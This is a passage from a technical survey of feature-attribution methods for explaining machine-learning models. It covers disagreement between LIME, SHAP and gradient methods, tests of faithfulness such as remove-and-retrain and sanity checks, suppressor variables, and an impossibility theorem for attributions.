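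Rank agreement is also very strict. If two rankings are identical except that one puts the other's top feature last, every other feature shifts by one place and rank agreement is zero. A softer version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks showed more agreement on the same data.

### Tables, text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. For the sampling-based methods, they either added samples until the scores stabilized or used far more samples than earlier work recommends, so sampling noise should explain little of the disagreement.

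The tabular experiments used a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees, each trained on the German credit and COMPAS datasets. COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, along with the risk group a commercial algorithm assigned them. Tree models have no useful gradients, so the comparison for those models covers only LIME and KernelSHAP.

The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The first two methods measure sensitivity and the other two measure contribution, and all four pairings across these groups disagreed consistently. This split appeared even for logistic regression. For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in roughly opposite orders.

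The methods disagreed about as much on the neural network as on logistic regression, or more. A simple possible explanation is that the methods compute different quantities, which can differ more as the model becomes more curved. Krishna and colleagues suggest instead that complex models make it harder for any method to find the true explanation, but this also assumes that there is one true list of scores.

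**Text.** The methods explained an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word. It was trained to sort news sentences into four topics. The comparison used the 11 top-ranked words, about a quarter of an average sentence.

**Images.** The test used ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches of each picture while the gradient methods scored pixels, so Krishna and colleagues compared methods only within each group.

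| Data | Methods compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | most pairs | rank agreement | below 0.1 |
| News sentences | plain gradient and gradient times input | feature agreement | 0.61 |
| News sentences | LIME with the other methods | average rank correlation | 0.27 |
| News sentences | KernelSHAP with the other methods | average rank correlation | 0.11 |
| Photographs, patches | LIME and KernelSHAP | rank correlation | 0.90 |
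| Photographs, patches | LIME and KernelSHAP | signed rank agreement | 0.82 |
| Photographs, pixels | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | rank correlation | 0.001 |

Rank agreement on text is low, but chance alone would give only about 0.02 for sentences of this length. On text, the methods split mainly into those that use gradients and those that remove words, so the grouping found on tables does not hold for every kind of data.

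The contrast between patches and pixels is probably due largely to the number of features. The patches came from a segmentation dataset that outlines whole objects, so a typical photograph had few patches to rank. A ranking of all the pixels includes thousands with scores close to zero, and the order of those pixels is mostly noise.

Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared three methods on DistilBERT, a small language model trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients consistently highlighted sentiment words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". KernelSHAP also found sentiment words, but its scores were noisier and changed with the reference data. Attention rollout, which combines the model's attention weights across layers, often gave high scores to punctuation and the marker that opens each sentence. Kancharla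 judged the results by inspection and did not calculate agreement scores, so the comparison shows what kinds of differences occur but not how large they are. Judging by inspection also partly rewards methods for highlighting the words people expect, whether or not the model relied on them.

### How people chose between conflicting explanations

In the user study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations of the COMPAS neural network. In 68% of their answers, they said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This is not an estimate of how often methods disagree, because Krishna and colleagues say they picked examples with high disagreement. (An appendix says the opposite, that they picked the examples with the highest rank correlation.)

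When participants saw a disagreement, they could choose either method or answer "it depends", which they did 38% of the time. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient times input in only 7%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- **Reputation (33%).** One method had a better theory behind it or a more recent paper.
- **Intuition (32%).** One explanation looked more plausible.
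- **Habit (23%).** LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for tables.

None of these reasons shows which explanation better matches the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky when the purpose is to find faults. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this could be a sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible would miss that sign.

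Fourteen participants said they ran into disagreements in their own work. Half of them used rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way of deciding. These 12 people make up the paper's headline figure of 86% who use ad hoc rules or are unsure. Only two participants proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

### Why two explanations differ

Before choosing a method, it helps to find out why the scores differ. There are five common reasons:

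| Source of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different question | one score is a sensitivity, the other a contribution | decide which one the user needs |
| Different reference input | one method compares a house with the average house, the other with zero floor area | use the same reference |
| Different output | one method explains the logit, the other the probability | explain the same output |
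| Different feature units | one method scores pixels, the other patches | score the same units |
| Estimation error | two runs of LIME give different scores | repeat the runs or take more samples |

Whether two methods agree can depend on which model output they explain. Suppose a logit starts at 0 and two features each add 4 to it. For the logit, each feature has a leave-one-out score of 4 and a Shapley value of 4. But whichever feature is added first raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.98, and the other raises it by less than 0.02. For the probability, each feature therefore has a leave-one-out score of about 0.02 and a Shapley value of about 0.25.

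The choice of feature units matters for tables too. Models often need a category such as occupation split into yes-or-no columns, one per occupation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) explained a model that received 106 columns, but it scored only the 12 original features, so occupation had one score instead of 15.

Patel also measured estimation error by running each method repeatedly on the same predictions. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Comparisons between LIME and another method should include the LIME figure, because some of the disagreement may come from variation between LIME's own runs.

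### The binning study

Patel's main aim was to test how rounding one feature affects explanations. Patel trained a random forest once to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept it fixed. A rounding step replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin before the data reached the forest. Patel used 3, 5 or 10 bins, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people each time.

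To judge whether a change in the score for age was large, Patel compared it with a *noise floor*, the typical change between two runs of the same method on unrounded data. A ratio above 1 means that rounding changed the score by more than a repeat run would:

| Bins | KernelSHAP: change ÷ noise floor | LIME: change ÷ noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
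| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's score for age changed by more than its noise floor in all six conditions, and LIME's did so in two. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeats. A ratio below 1 means that a user who ran LIME once before and once after the rounding could not tell the effect of rounding from noise. Rounding may still have had an effect, because each comparison between rounded and unrounded data used the same random samples, whereas the noise floor compared runs with different samples.

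It would be tempting to conclude that LIME is more robust to rounding, but the two methods were not explaining the same thing. KernelSHAP builds its altered inputs by mixing the person's values with those of reference people. Rounding the ages after mixing gives the same result as rounding them before, so

KernelSHAP(f with rounding, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, rounded x, rounded B)

where x is the explained person and B is the set of reference people. With three equal-width bins, everyone under about 41 becomes 29.2 years old. If the explained person is 40 and a reference person is 25, swapping their ages now changes nothing. If the reference person is 60, the comparison is between ages 29.2 and 53.5 instead of 40 and 60. KernelSHAP's scores therefore change because the model really does receive different people to compare.

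LIME draws random ages around the original, unrounded data. The forest receives a sampled age of 43 as 53.5, but the surrogate still uses 43. LIME therefore fits a straight line to a step function, and a line across several steps can have much the same slope as before the rounding. Patel had switched off LIME's own binning, so its coefficients were slopes. When rounding shifts the prediction, KernelSHAP's scores must account for the shift because of completeness, whereas LIME's intercept can account for it instead.

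Patel considers both explanations possible, and thinks LIME's noise could also be hiding a real effect. The experiment can't distinguish between these three possibilities, but a narrower LIME kernel might. If LIME is smoothing over the steps, its scores should start to respond once the neighbourhood is narrower than a bin.

The usual checks would have missed the changes in the scores. Rounding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people and barely affected the forest's accuracy. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bins, the predicted class stayed the same while KernelSHAP's score for age changed more than it did in almost all of its repeat runs. The median rank correlation with the original explanation never fell below 0.979, and the top three features usually stayed the same. These explanations would count as nearly identical by Krishna and colleagues' measures, which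 don't depend on the sizes of the scores. The study covers only one feature and one model, so the ratios may be very different for others.

### A check for comparable settings

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and reference inputs.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger budget.
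4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the settings match and approximation error does not account for the difference.

Many published comparisons fail at the second step. The plain gradient has no value function or reference input, so it is expected to disagree with KernelSHAP. In the binning study, LIME and KernelSHAP explained the same probability and scored the same 12 features, but KernelSHAP took its replacement values from 40 real people, while LIME drew its samples from summary statistics of the training data. The noise floor covers only part of the third step because it measures random variation but not errors that every run shares.

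Sarpong and Commey draw a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. They argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, reference input, path and distribution of altered inputs. Otherwise, it reflects differences in those choices.

Disagreement between the methods can reveal how a model behaves and does not necessarily mean that one of them is at fault. If a model simply adds up its features' effects and the methods use the same reference, leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and the coefficients of an unpenalised LIME fit are all equal. A difference larger than the estimation error therefore shows that the features interact. In the sickness example, each symptom had a leave-one-out score of −3 and a Shapley value of +1. With two features, this difference of −4 is half of the interaction, which is the −8 in the formula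 5a + 5b − 8ab. A gradient of zero and a large Integrated Gradients score together show something that neither shows alone, which is that the output changed on the way from the reference and is flat at the input.

The principle also works poorly for methods that share every setting. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling estimate the same Shapley values, so any disagreement between them comes from estimation error and is not very informative. A better rule is to change one setting at a time. If only the weighting of the masks differs, a disagreement is evidence of interactions. If only the reference input differs, a disagreement shows how the explanation depends on that input.

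Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, treat disagreements as a source of insight, which is almost the opposite of Sarpong and Commey's view. Their software shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME scores side by side for one random forest, along with rules extracted from its trees. Three specialists who tested it found it useful for spotting influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions. However, users judge agreement by eye, and the three methods can differ in both their value functions and their weights. A contradiction on the screen is therefore a reason to investigate, and the four-step check would help to find its cause.

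### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Methods can agree because they all miss the same effect. In the earlier sin(πx) example, LIME, KernelSHAP and the leave-one-out score all give zero. Many people nonetheless treat agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is reliable. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees, for example, wanted different methods to give "consistent insights" about the most important features.

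A method can also give similar explanations for models that work differently. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models on each of two datasets and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models of Californian house prices and 27 of wine quality. They then ran SHAP and LIME on all of them and checked how often two models had different top features for the same input:

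| Data | SHAP: pairs of models with different top features | LIME: pairs of models with different top features |
|---|---|---|
| House prices | 10% | 3% |
| Wine quality | 12% | under 1% |

Spieker and colleagues leave open whether the models rely on the same feature or LIME's linear fit hides the differences between them. When SHAP gave two models different top features, they tested whether each model responded more strongly than the other to a shift in its own top feature. The test failed in 76% of cases for house prices and 66% for wine, which they take as a hint that SHAP's differences often come from the method. However, the test measures sensitivity and SHAP measures contribution, so the test could also fail when the difference in contribution is real.

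Using several methods is still better than relying on one. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared heatmaps for three chest X-ray classifiers before and after the final stage of training. With LayerCAM, the highlighted regions of the InceptionV3 network overlapped by 78% on average, ahead of DenseNet201 at 70%. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 came first at 69% and InceptionV3 fell to 64%. A developer who used only one method could have judged either network more stable, depending on the method. Elangovan and Ting argue that anyone who claims stability in general should test several methods or limit the claim to the one they used, though they do not require the methods to agree. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both based on gradients, so they may share weaknesses that a method based on masks would not have.

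Agreement is more informative when the methods work differently. If Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give similar scores with the same output and reference, the result probably doesn't depend much on which one the user picked. It could still change with another reference, as it did when the score for the box's height went from positive to negative under both methods.

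## Tests of which method is faithful

Two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model, so researchers have also tried to test faithfulness directly. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, whether or not people find it plausible. Nobody knows the correct scores for a trained network, so each test needs a substitute for them, such as a model simple enough to read or the drop in accuracy when features are removed. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Much of this disagreement comes from the substitutes.

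### Models with known answers

One approach is to explain a model simple enough to see which features it uses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two such classifiers, a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. They restricted both so that no prediction depended on more than 10 words. They then calculated each explanation's recall, the share of the words the classifier used that were among the explanation's 10 highest-ranked words.

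LIME's average recall was above 90% for both classifiers and both kinds of review. A gradient method scored well below that. A greedy procedure, which keeps removing the most influential word until the prediction changes, did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression. It did much worse on decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

This result provides little evidence about gradient saliency as people use it today. The test used a gradient method from Baehrens and colleagues, which fits a smooth approximation to the whole classifier and then takes the approximation's gradient. Ribeiro and colleagues think its recall was low because a classifier with so many inputs is hard to approximate. The logistic regression's own gradient is proportional to its weights. Among the words in a review, that gradient is non-zero for exactly those the classifier uses,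 so its recall would be 100%. The tree has no useful gradient. Recall also ignores the order, size and sign of the scores, so a method could find all the right words and get every sign wrong.

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compared methods from all three families on the same neural networks, and scored the order of the features too. Katakam generated data from known formulas with 20 features, of which only the first five or six affected the outcome, and trained networks to choose between three classes. In the linear task, each class's score is a weighted sum of features. The sparse task uses squares, sines and a product, and the interaction task uses mostly products, such as x₀x₁ + x₂. The "correct" attribution of a feature is the slope of the true formula multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, ignoring the sign. The table shows the average rank correlation with these correct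 scores:

| Method | Linear task | Sparse task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's own method) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

LIME was the best of the four established methods on the linear task and the worst on the other two. On the interaction task, it gave 63% of its total attribution to features that had no effect on the outcome, compared with 50% for SHAP. Scoring all 20 features equally would have given those features 70%. A linear surrogate probably fails on products because it averages over a wide neighbourhood. The slope of x₀x₁ with respect to x₀ is x₁, which is positive for about half the data and negative for the rest, so the average is close to zero.

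Katakam's own method came first on all three tasks. It filters the gradient, keeping the directions in which the network's output varies consistently across the training data and discarding the rest as noise. Ranking first may not mean it is more faithful, because the test takes the correct scores from the formula that generated the data, not from the network. On the two nonlinear tasks, the networks classified 100% of their training data correctly but only about 85% of new data, so they had memorised some noise and may have used irrelevant features. If they did, a filter that hid this would score better than a method that revealed it.

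Another weakness of the correct scores is that the labels don't determine them. As with the logits that Srinivas and Fleuret studied, adding 5x₀ to all three class scores would change the "correct" attribution of x₀ but leave every label unchanged. A network can't learn from the labels which version of the formula produced them, which may be one reason no method achieved a correlation above about 0.7.

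Image studies often use human annotations instead and calculate how much of a heatmap falls on the object, which measures plausibility. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained classifiers on pictures of clothes that also contained shortcuts, such as a coloured square that usually matched the label. Adding a training penalty that pushed the gradient map towards the object raised the share of the map on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on pictures where the shortcut no longer matched the label rose by at most 1.6 points.

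### Removing features and retraining

In a deletion test, the tester replaces the features that a method ranks highest with a fixed value and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly as more features are replaced. The tester doesn't need to know the correct attribution scores to run this test.

However, accuracy can also fall because the altered inputs look unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 image classifier correctly labelled 76.68% of ImageNet test photographs, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original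 network failed mainly because the altered photographs were unlike its training data.

Their solution is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Calculate the attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and repeat this five times.
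4. Measure the new networks' accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the ranking.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested the effect of removing features on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. It ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. When the model was not retrained, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. When it was retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

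On three large collections of photographs, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. They also did no better than a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network. SmoothGrad was no improvement, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

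The comparison with random rankings may understate how well the basic methods work. Hooker and colleagues also found that squaring the scores in a single map lifted these methods slightly above random. Squaring would not have changed the rankings if they had ordered pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so they probably ranked the original maps by signed value, which treats pixels with large negative scores as the least important.

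The original ROAR study did not test LIME or Shapley values. Adding methods is hard because of the computation involved, and the study already needed 540 altered datasets. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on the much smaller CIFAR-10 images and included DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks. With either DeepSHAP or Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did clearly better than both.

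The methods score almost the same under ROAR on tabular data. Katakam ran the test on income data for 45,222 people and credit card data for 30,000 customers, after averaging each method's attributions into one ranking per dataset. The retrained networks' accuracy, averaged over all levels of removal, ranged across methods from 78.8% to 80.1% on the income data and from 74.9% to 76.7% on the credit data. Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and LIME on the other. Averaging the attributions also discards most of the information specific to individual predictions.

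#### Objections to retraining

The retrained network differs from the one that the attributions explain. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. A faithful explanation ranks the first one highly, but when the tester removes it, the retrained network learns to use the second and accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should drop suddenly once the last copy of the information is gone. That can reveal redundant features, but it doesn't show which copy the original model used.

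ROAR also tends to give blurry maps better scores. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the attribution maps before running the test. The blurring used only the map, so it could not add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later version of the test meant to remove some of ROAR's confounds.

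The likely reason is that a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a large hole. Song and colleagues removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, without using any explanation to choose the pixels. The retrained network's accuracy was 71% when they removed random pixels and 28% when they removed a random rectangle of the same area. This could also explain Grad-CAM's good result on CIFAR-10, because its maps are coarse and smooth. The CIFAR-10 study raised this possibility too. Its own method had been slightly behind Grad-CAM, but caught up when its maps were smoothed.

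Blurring can legitimately improve a map that contains the right scores plus noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels can bring the ranking closer to the truth without adding information. This could partly explain the 76 improvements, but not the result for random rectangles, where there was no map to improve.

Song and colleagues also construct a case where the score improves although the map loses all its information about the model. An image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label always equals the first pixel. The model may rely on either pixel, and the map correctly shows which. Replacing every map with one that always ranks the first pixel higher gives the best possible ROAR result, because removing the top-ranked pixel then always destroys the information about the label. But the new map is the same for every model. In this case, ROAR measures where the data contain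 information about the label, not which pixel the model uses.

Deletion tests without retraining don't establish which method is faithful either, since Han and colleagues found that the value used to replace deleted features largely determines which methods score best.

### Scrambling the network

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it should change when someone replaces the learned weights with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by randomising a network one layer at a time, starting at the output, and comparing each new map with the original. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

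The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the input, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector and hardly changed even when every weight was random, so they can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. In one example, randomising several blocks of layers left the outline of a bird visible, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the original ones. But the signed scores' correlation with the originals fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

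Both methods multiply by the input, so black pixels score zero even in an untrained network. Every map of a white digit on a black background therefore shows the digit's shape, and only the scores inside it depend on the network. Zero is the correct contribution for the background, because those pixels already equal the black reference. But someone who sees only the sizes of the scores can easily mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

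The main comparison covered only methods that use gradients. LIME and Shapley values could hardly fail this test, because they calculate every score from the model's outputs, which change when the weights are scrambled. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which introduces a method based on game theory, reports that all the methods it compared passed when every weight was random. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, though, because a method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would also pass.

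*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that failing the test is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the maps of a trained and a random network may both show that object because there is little else to show. The study therefore trained networks on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The maps of the trained networks highlighted that object and looked different from those of a random network. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient both passed this version, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

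### Rebuilding the model from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a model uses its features, a reader should be able to work out the model's predictions from it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn part of this idea into a property called consistency, which requires inputs with the same explanation to have the same prediction. They prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent and that LIME is not. Gradients are not consistent either, because two inputs can have the same gradient but different predictions.

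SHAP's consistency follows from completeness alone, so a method that always assigned the whole difference from the reference output to the first feature would be just as consistent.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a more demanding test, in which the individual scores matter:

1. Calculate attributions for a sample of training cases.
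2. For each feature, average the attributions of cases with similar values. This gives a curve of the feature's typical effect at each value.
3. For a new case, read each feature's effect off its curve and add the effects up, along with a constant.
4. Measure how well these sums match the model's predictions on new data, using R².

For example, if houses of about 120 square metres have an average attribution of +$40,000 for floor area, the reconstruction adds $40,000 for any new house of that size. LIME's coefficients are slopes in this study, so Selbæk and Hammer multiply each one by the feature's distance from its average. They also include partial dependence, an older method that sets one feature to a given value in every case and averages the model's predictions.

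The table shows the average results on 13 real datasets with four kinds of model:

| How the predictions are rebuilt | SHAP | Partial dependence | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up the curves as they are | 0.798 | 0.702 | 0.540 |
| Rescale each curve by regression, then add | 0.823 | 0.805 | 0.762 |
| Average the predictions of nearby surrogates | not applicable | not applicable | 0.463 |

SHAP ranked first and LIME last, but how far LIME fell behind depends on the construction. LIME's software fits the surrogate with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients towards zero, so its curves can have roughly the right shape but be too flat. Rescaling corrects this and raises LIME's R² by 0.22, compared with 0.025 for SHAP. A user who needs only the relative effects of a feature's values would lose much less by using LIME than one who needs their sizes. The construction in the last row is closest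 to how LIME is meant to be used, because it uses each surrogate near the case it was fitted to, but it gave the worst result.

SHAP has an advantage in this test because its scores for each training case already add up to the right total. Its lead over partial dependence also depends on correlations in the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation to the model. SHAP was worse than partial dependence by 0.005 on five artificial datasets with independent features, but better by 0.096 on the real datasets, where features are correlated.

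Selbæk and Hammer ran a control experiment to measure how much of the result comes from the averaging in step 2. They built curves from the model's own predictions, without any attributions, and rescaled them, which gave an R² of 0.781. LIME's rescaled R² is lower, at 0.762, although they write that the control does worse than every explanation method. SHAP's is only about 0.04 higher than the control's, so even the best method's attributions add little to simple averages of the predictions.

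They also warn against a reasonable-looking test that can't distinguish SHAP values from invented scores with the same totals. It predicts a new case by averaging the *sums* of the SHAP values of nearby training cases. Completeness fixes each sum, so the result is just an average of the model's predictions for those neighbours. For regression models, LIME's software stores both the coefficients and a copy with the signs reversed, and reading the wrong one reverses every explanation. The team made this mistake during development and caught it.

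#### Testing the tests

Selbæk and Hammer used the same data to check six measures of explanation quality, including their own. They deliberately damaged explanations by adding noise to the curves or shuffling the effects among a feature's values, then recorded how often each measure gave the intact version the better score, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

| Measure | What it looks at | Intact version preferred, average | Intact version preferred to the shuffled one |
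|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | whether scores match the output change when sets of features are set to average | 98% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding the predictions | R² on new data | 97% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | how much scores change when the input changes slightly | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | errors in predicting the effect of small random changes | 74% | 35% |
| Sparseness | whether a few features get most of the attribution | 35% | 29% |
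| Complexity | how widely the attribution is spread | 32% | 28% |

The last two measures usually rated the damaged explanation above the intact one. They measure how concentrated the scores are, and noise tends to inflate a few scores. Infidelity handled heavy noise well but usually rated the shuffled version above the intact one, probably because shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects. The comparison may favour the rebuilding test, since the damage was done to the curves it uses. But a measure that rates shuffled explanations above intact ones can't be a reliable guide to faithfulness. The study included no gradient methods.

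### Credit for features that only cancel noise

A *suppressor variable* is a feature that carries no information about the target by itself but helps the model remove noise from another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one region of the brain. To detect it as accurately as possible, the model may also use a probe in an unaffected region that records only noise. An explanation may then highlight both regions.

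In the simplest version, the first feature is signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = d. The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. Suppose the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, so that x₁ = 5, x₂ = 2 and the output is 3. If s and d are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the methods give:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
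| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| LIME without a penalty, Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, with zero as the reference | 5 | −2 |
| Shapley values with conditional removal | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Covariance of each feature with the output, divided by the output's variance | 1 | 0 |

All three families give x₂ a non-zero score. Conditional removal lowers the score here, but not to zero, because x₂ becomes informative once x₁ is known. Only the last row has a score of zero, because the noise is unrelated to the output.

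Gjølbye and colleagues extend the covariance idea to nonlinear models with a method called PatternLocal. It fits a local surrogate, then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output among real cases near the input. They tested it on the function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The noise d cancels, so the function equals s₁s₂, but its slope with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is rarely zero. Over 2,500 simulated cases, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient all gave x₃ substantial scores, while PatternLocal gave it scores of almost zero.

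PatternLocal also beat the established methods on most of the study's artificial images, where the correct explanation was the outline of a shape on a noisy background. But when the shapes could move and rotate and neighbouring pixels shared noise, two edge detectors did as well or better. A method can therefore match the expected picture without using any information about the model, as with the saliency maps that resemble edge detectors.

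Whether a suppressor's score is an error depends on what the explanation is for. A doctor who sees the unaffected region highlighted may wrongly conclude that it is involved in the disease. An engineer needs to know that the model relies on the probe, because if the probe fails and reads 0, the output in the example jumps from 3 to 5. Faithfulness is usually defined relative to the model, and by that definition a score of zero would be wrong.

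Gjølbye and colleagues argue that PatternLocal explains the model because it uses the surrogate's output, whereas using the true labels would "explain the task". This is only partly convincing, because PatternLocal's scores also depend on which features happen to vary together in the data, so two datasets could give different scores for the same function. Chen and colleagues described the same choice between being true to the model and true to the data for Shapley values, and it also accounts for the zero score in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example.

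### Whether any ranking survives

The table sets the main results side by side:

| Test | Gradient methods | LIME | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on simple text classifiers | low, but for the gradient of an approximation | above 90% | not tested |
| Known formula, linear | 0.52 to 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Known formula, interactions | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Retraining on images | worse than random, except for squared versions and VarGrad | not tested | DeepSHAP similar to Integrated Gradients |
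| Retraining on tables | close to the others | close to the others | close to the others |
| Scrambled weights | plain gradient passes, Guided Backprop fails on ordinary images | hard to fail | hard to fail |
| Rebuilding the predictions | not tested | 0.54, or 0.76 rescaled | 0.80, or 0.82 rescaled |
| Suppressor variables | credited | credited | credited |

No ranking of the three families holds across all the tests. In one study, LIME drops from first to last among the established methods when the formula changes from a sum to products. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients do worse than SHAP on the synthetic tabular data, but Integrated Gradients does as well as DeepSHAP on the pixels of small photographs.

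The most consistent result is that SHAP beats LIME on nonlinear models of tabular data. It holds for both of Katakam's nonlinear tasks and both ways of adding up the curves. LIME was ahead on the linear task and very slightly ahead in both retraining tests on real tables, but those gaps were too small to matter. Both studies that favour SHAP measure something close to a contribution, so they don't show which method gives better sensitivities.

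Details within a family of methods can matter more than the choice of family. SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared average the same noisy gradients, but in the retraining test on photographs, SmoothGrad did worse than random and SmoothGrad-Squared did far better. Rescaling LIME's curves raised its R² by more than twice the margin by which SHAP beat partial dependence.

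## What a reader can infer from the scores

People who ask for an explanation often want to know what would happen if the input changed. Someone refused a loan wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark. Attributions reduce a whole function to one number per feature, so even faithful scores may not be enough to answer these questions.

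### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem as a hypothesis test. A user picks a feature and a range around its current value, then must choose between two descriptions of the model in that range, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". The user knows the model's class and sees the attributions, but can't run the model. The user may apply any rule to turn the attributions into an answer, including a randomized one.

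The rule has two success rates, one for models that fit the first description and one for models that fit the second. Each is the lowest rate over all the models in the class that fit that description. Statisticians call these rates specificity and sensitivity, though this sensitivity is unrelated to slopes. A user who ignores the scores and answers "falls" 30% of the time has success rates of 0.7 and 0.3, and the two rates add up to 1 whatever percentage the user chooses.

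By the theorem, no rule can achieve a total above 1 if the attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

For each behaviour the user asks about, the class of models must also contain models that behave that way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it, with a few pieces. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. Finally, some of the reference data must lie outside the range.

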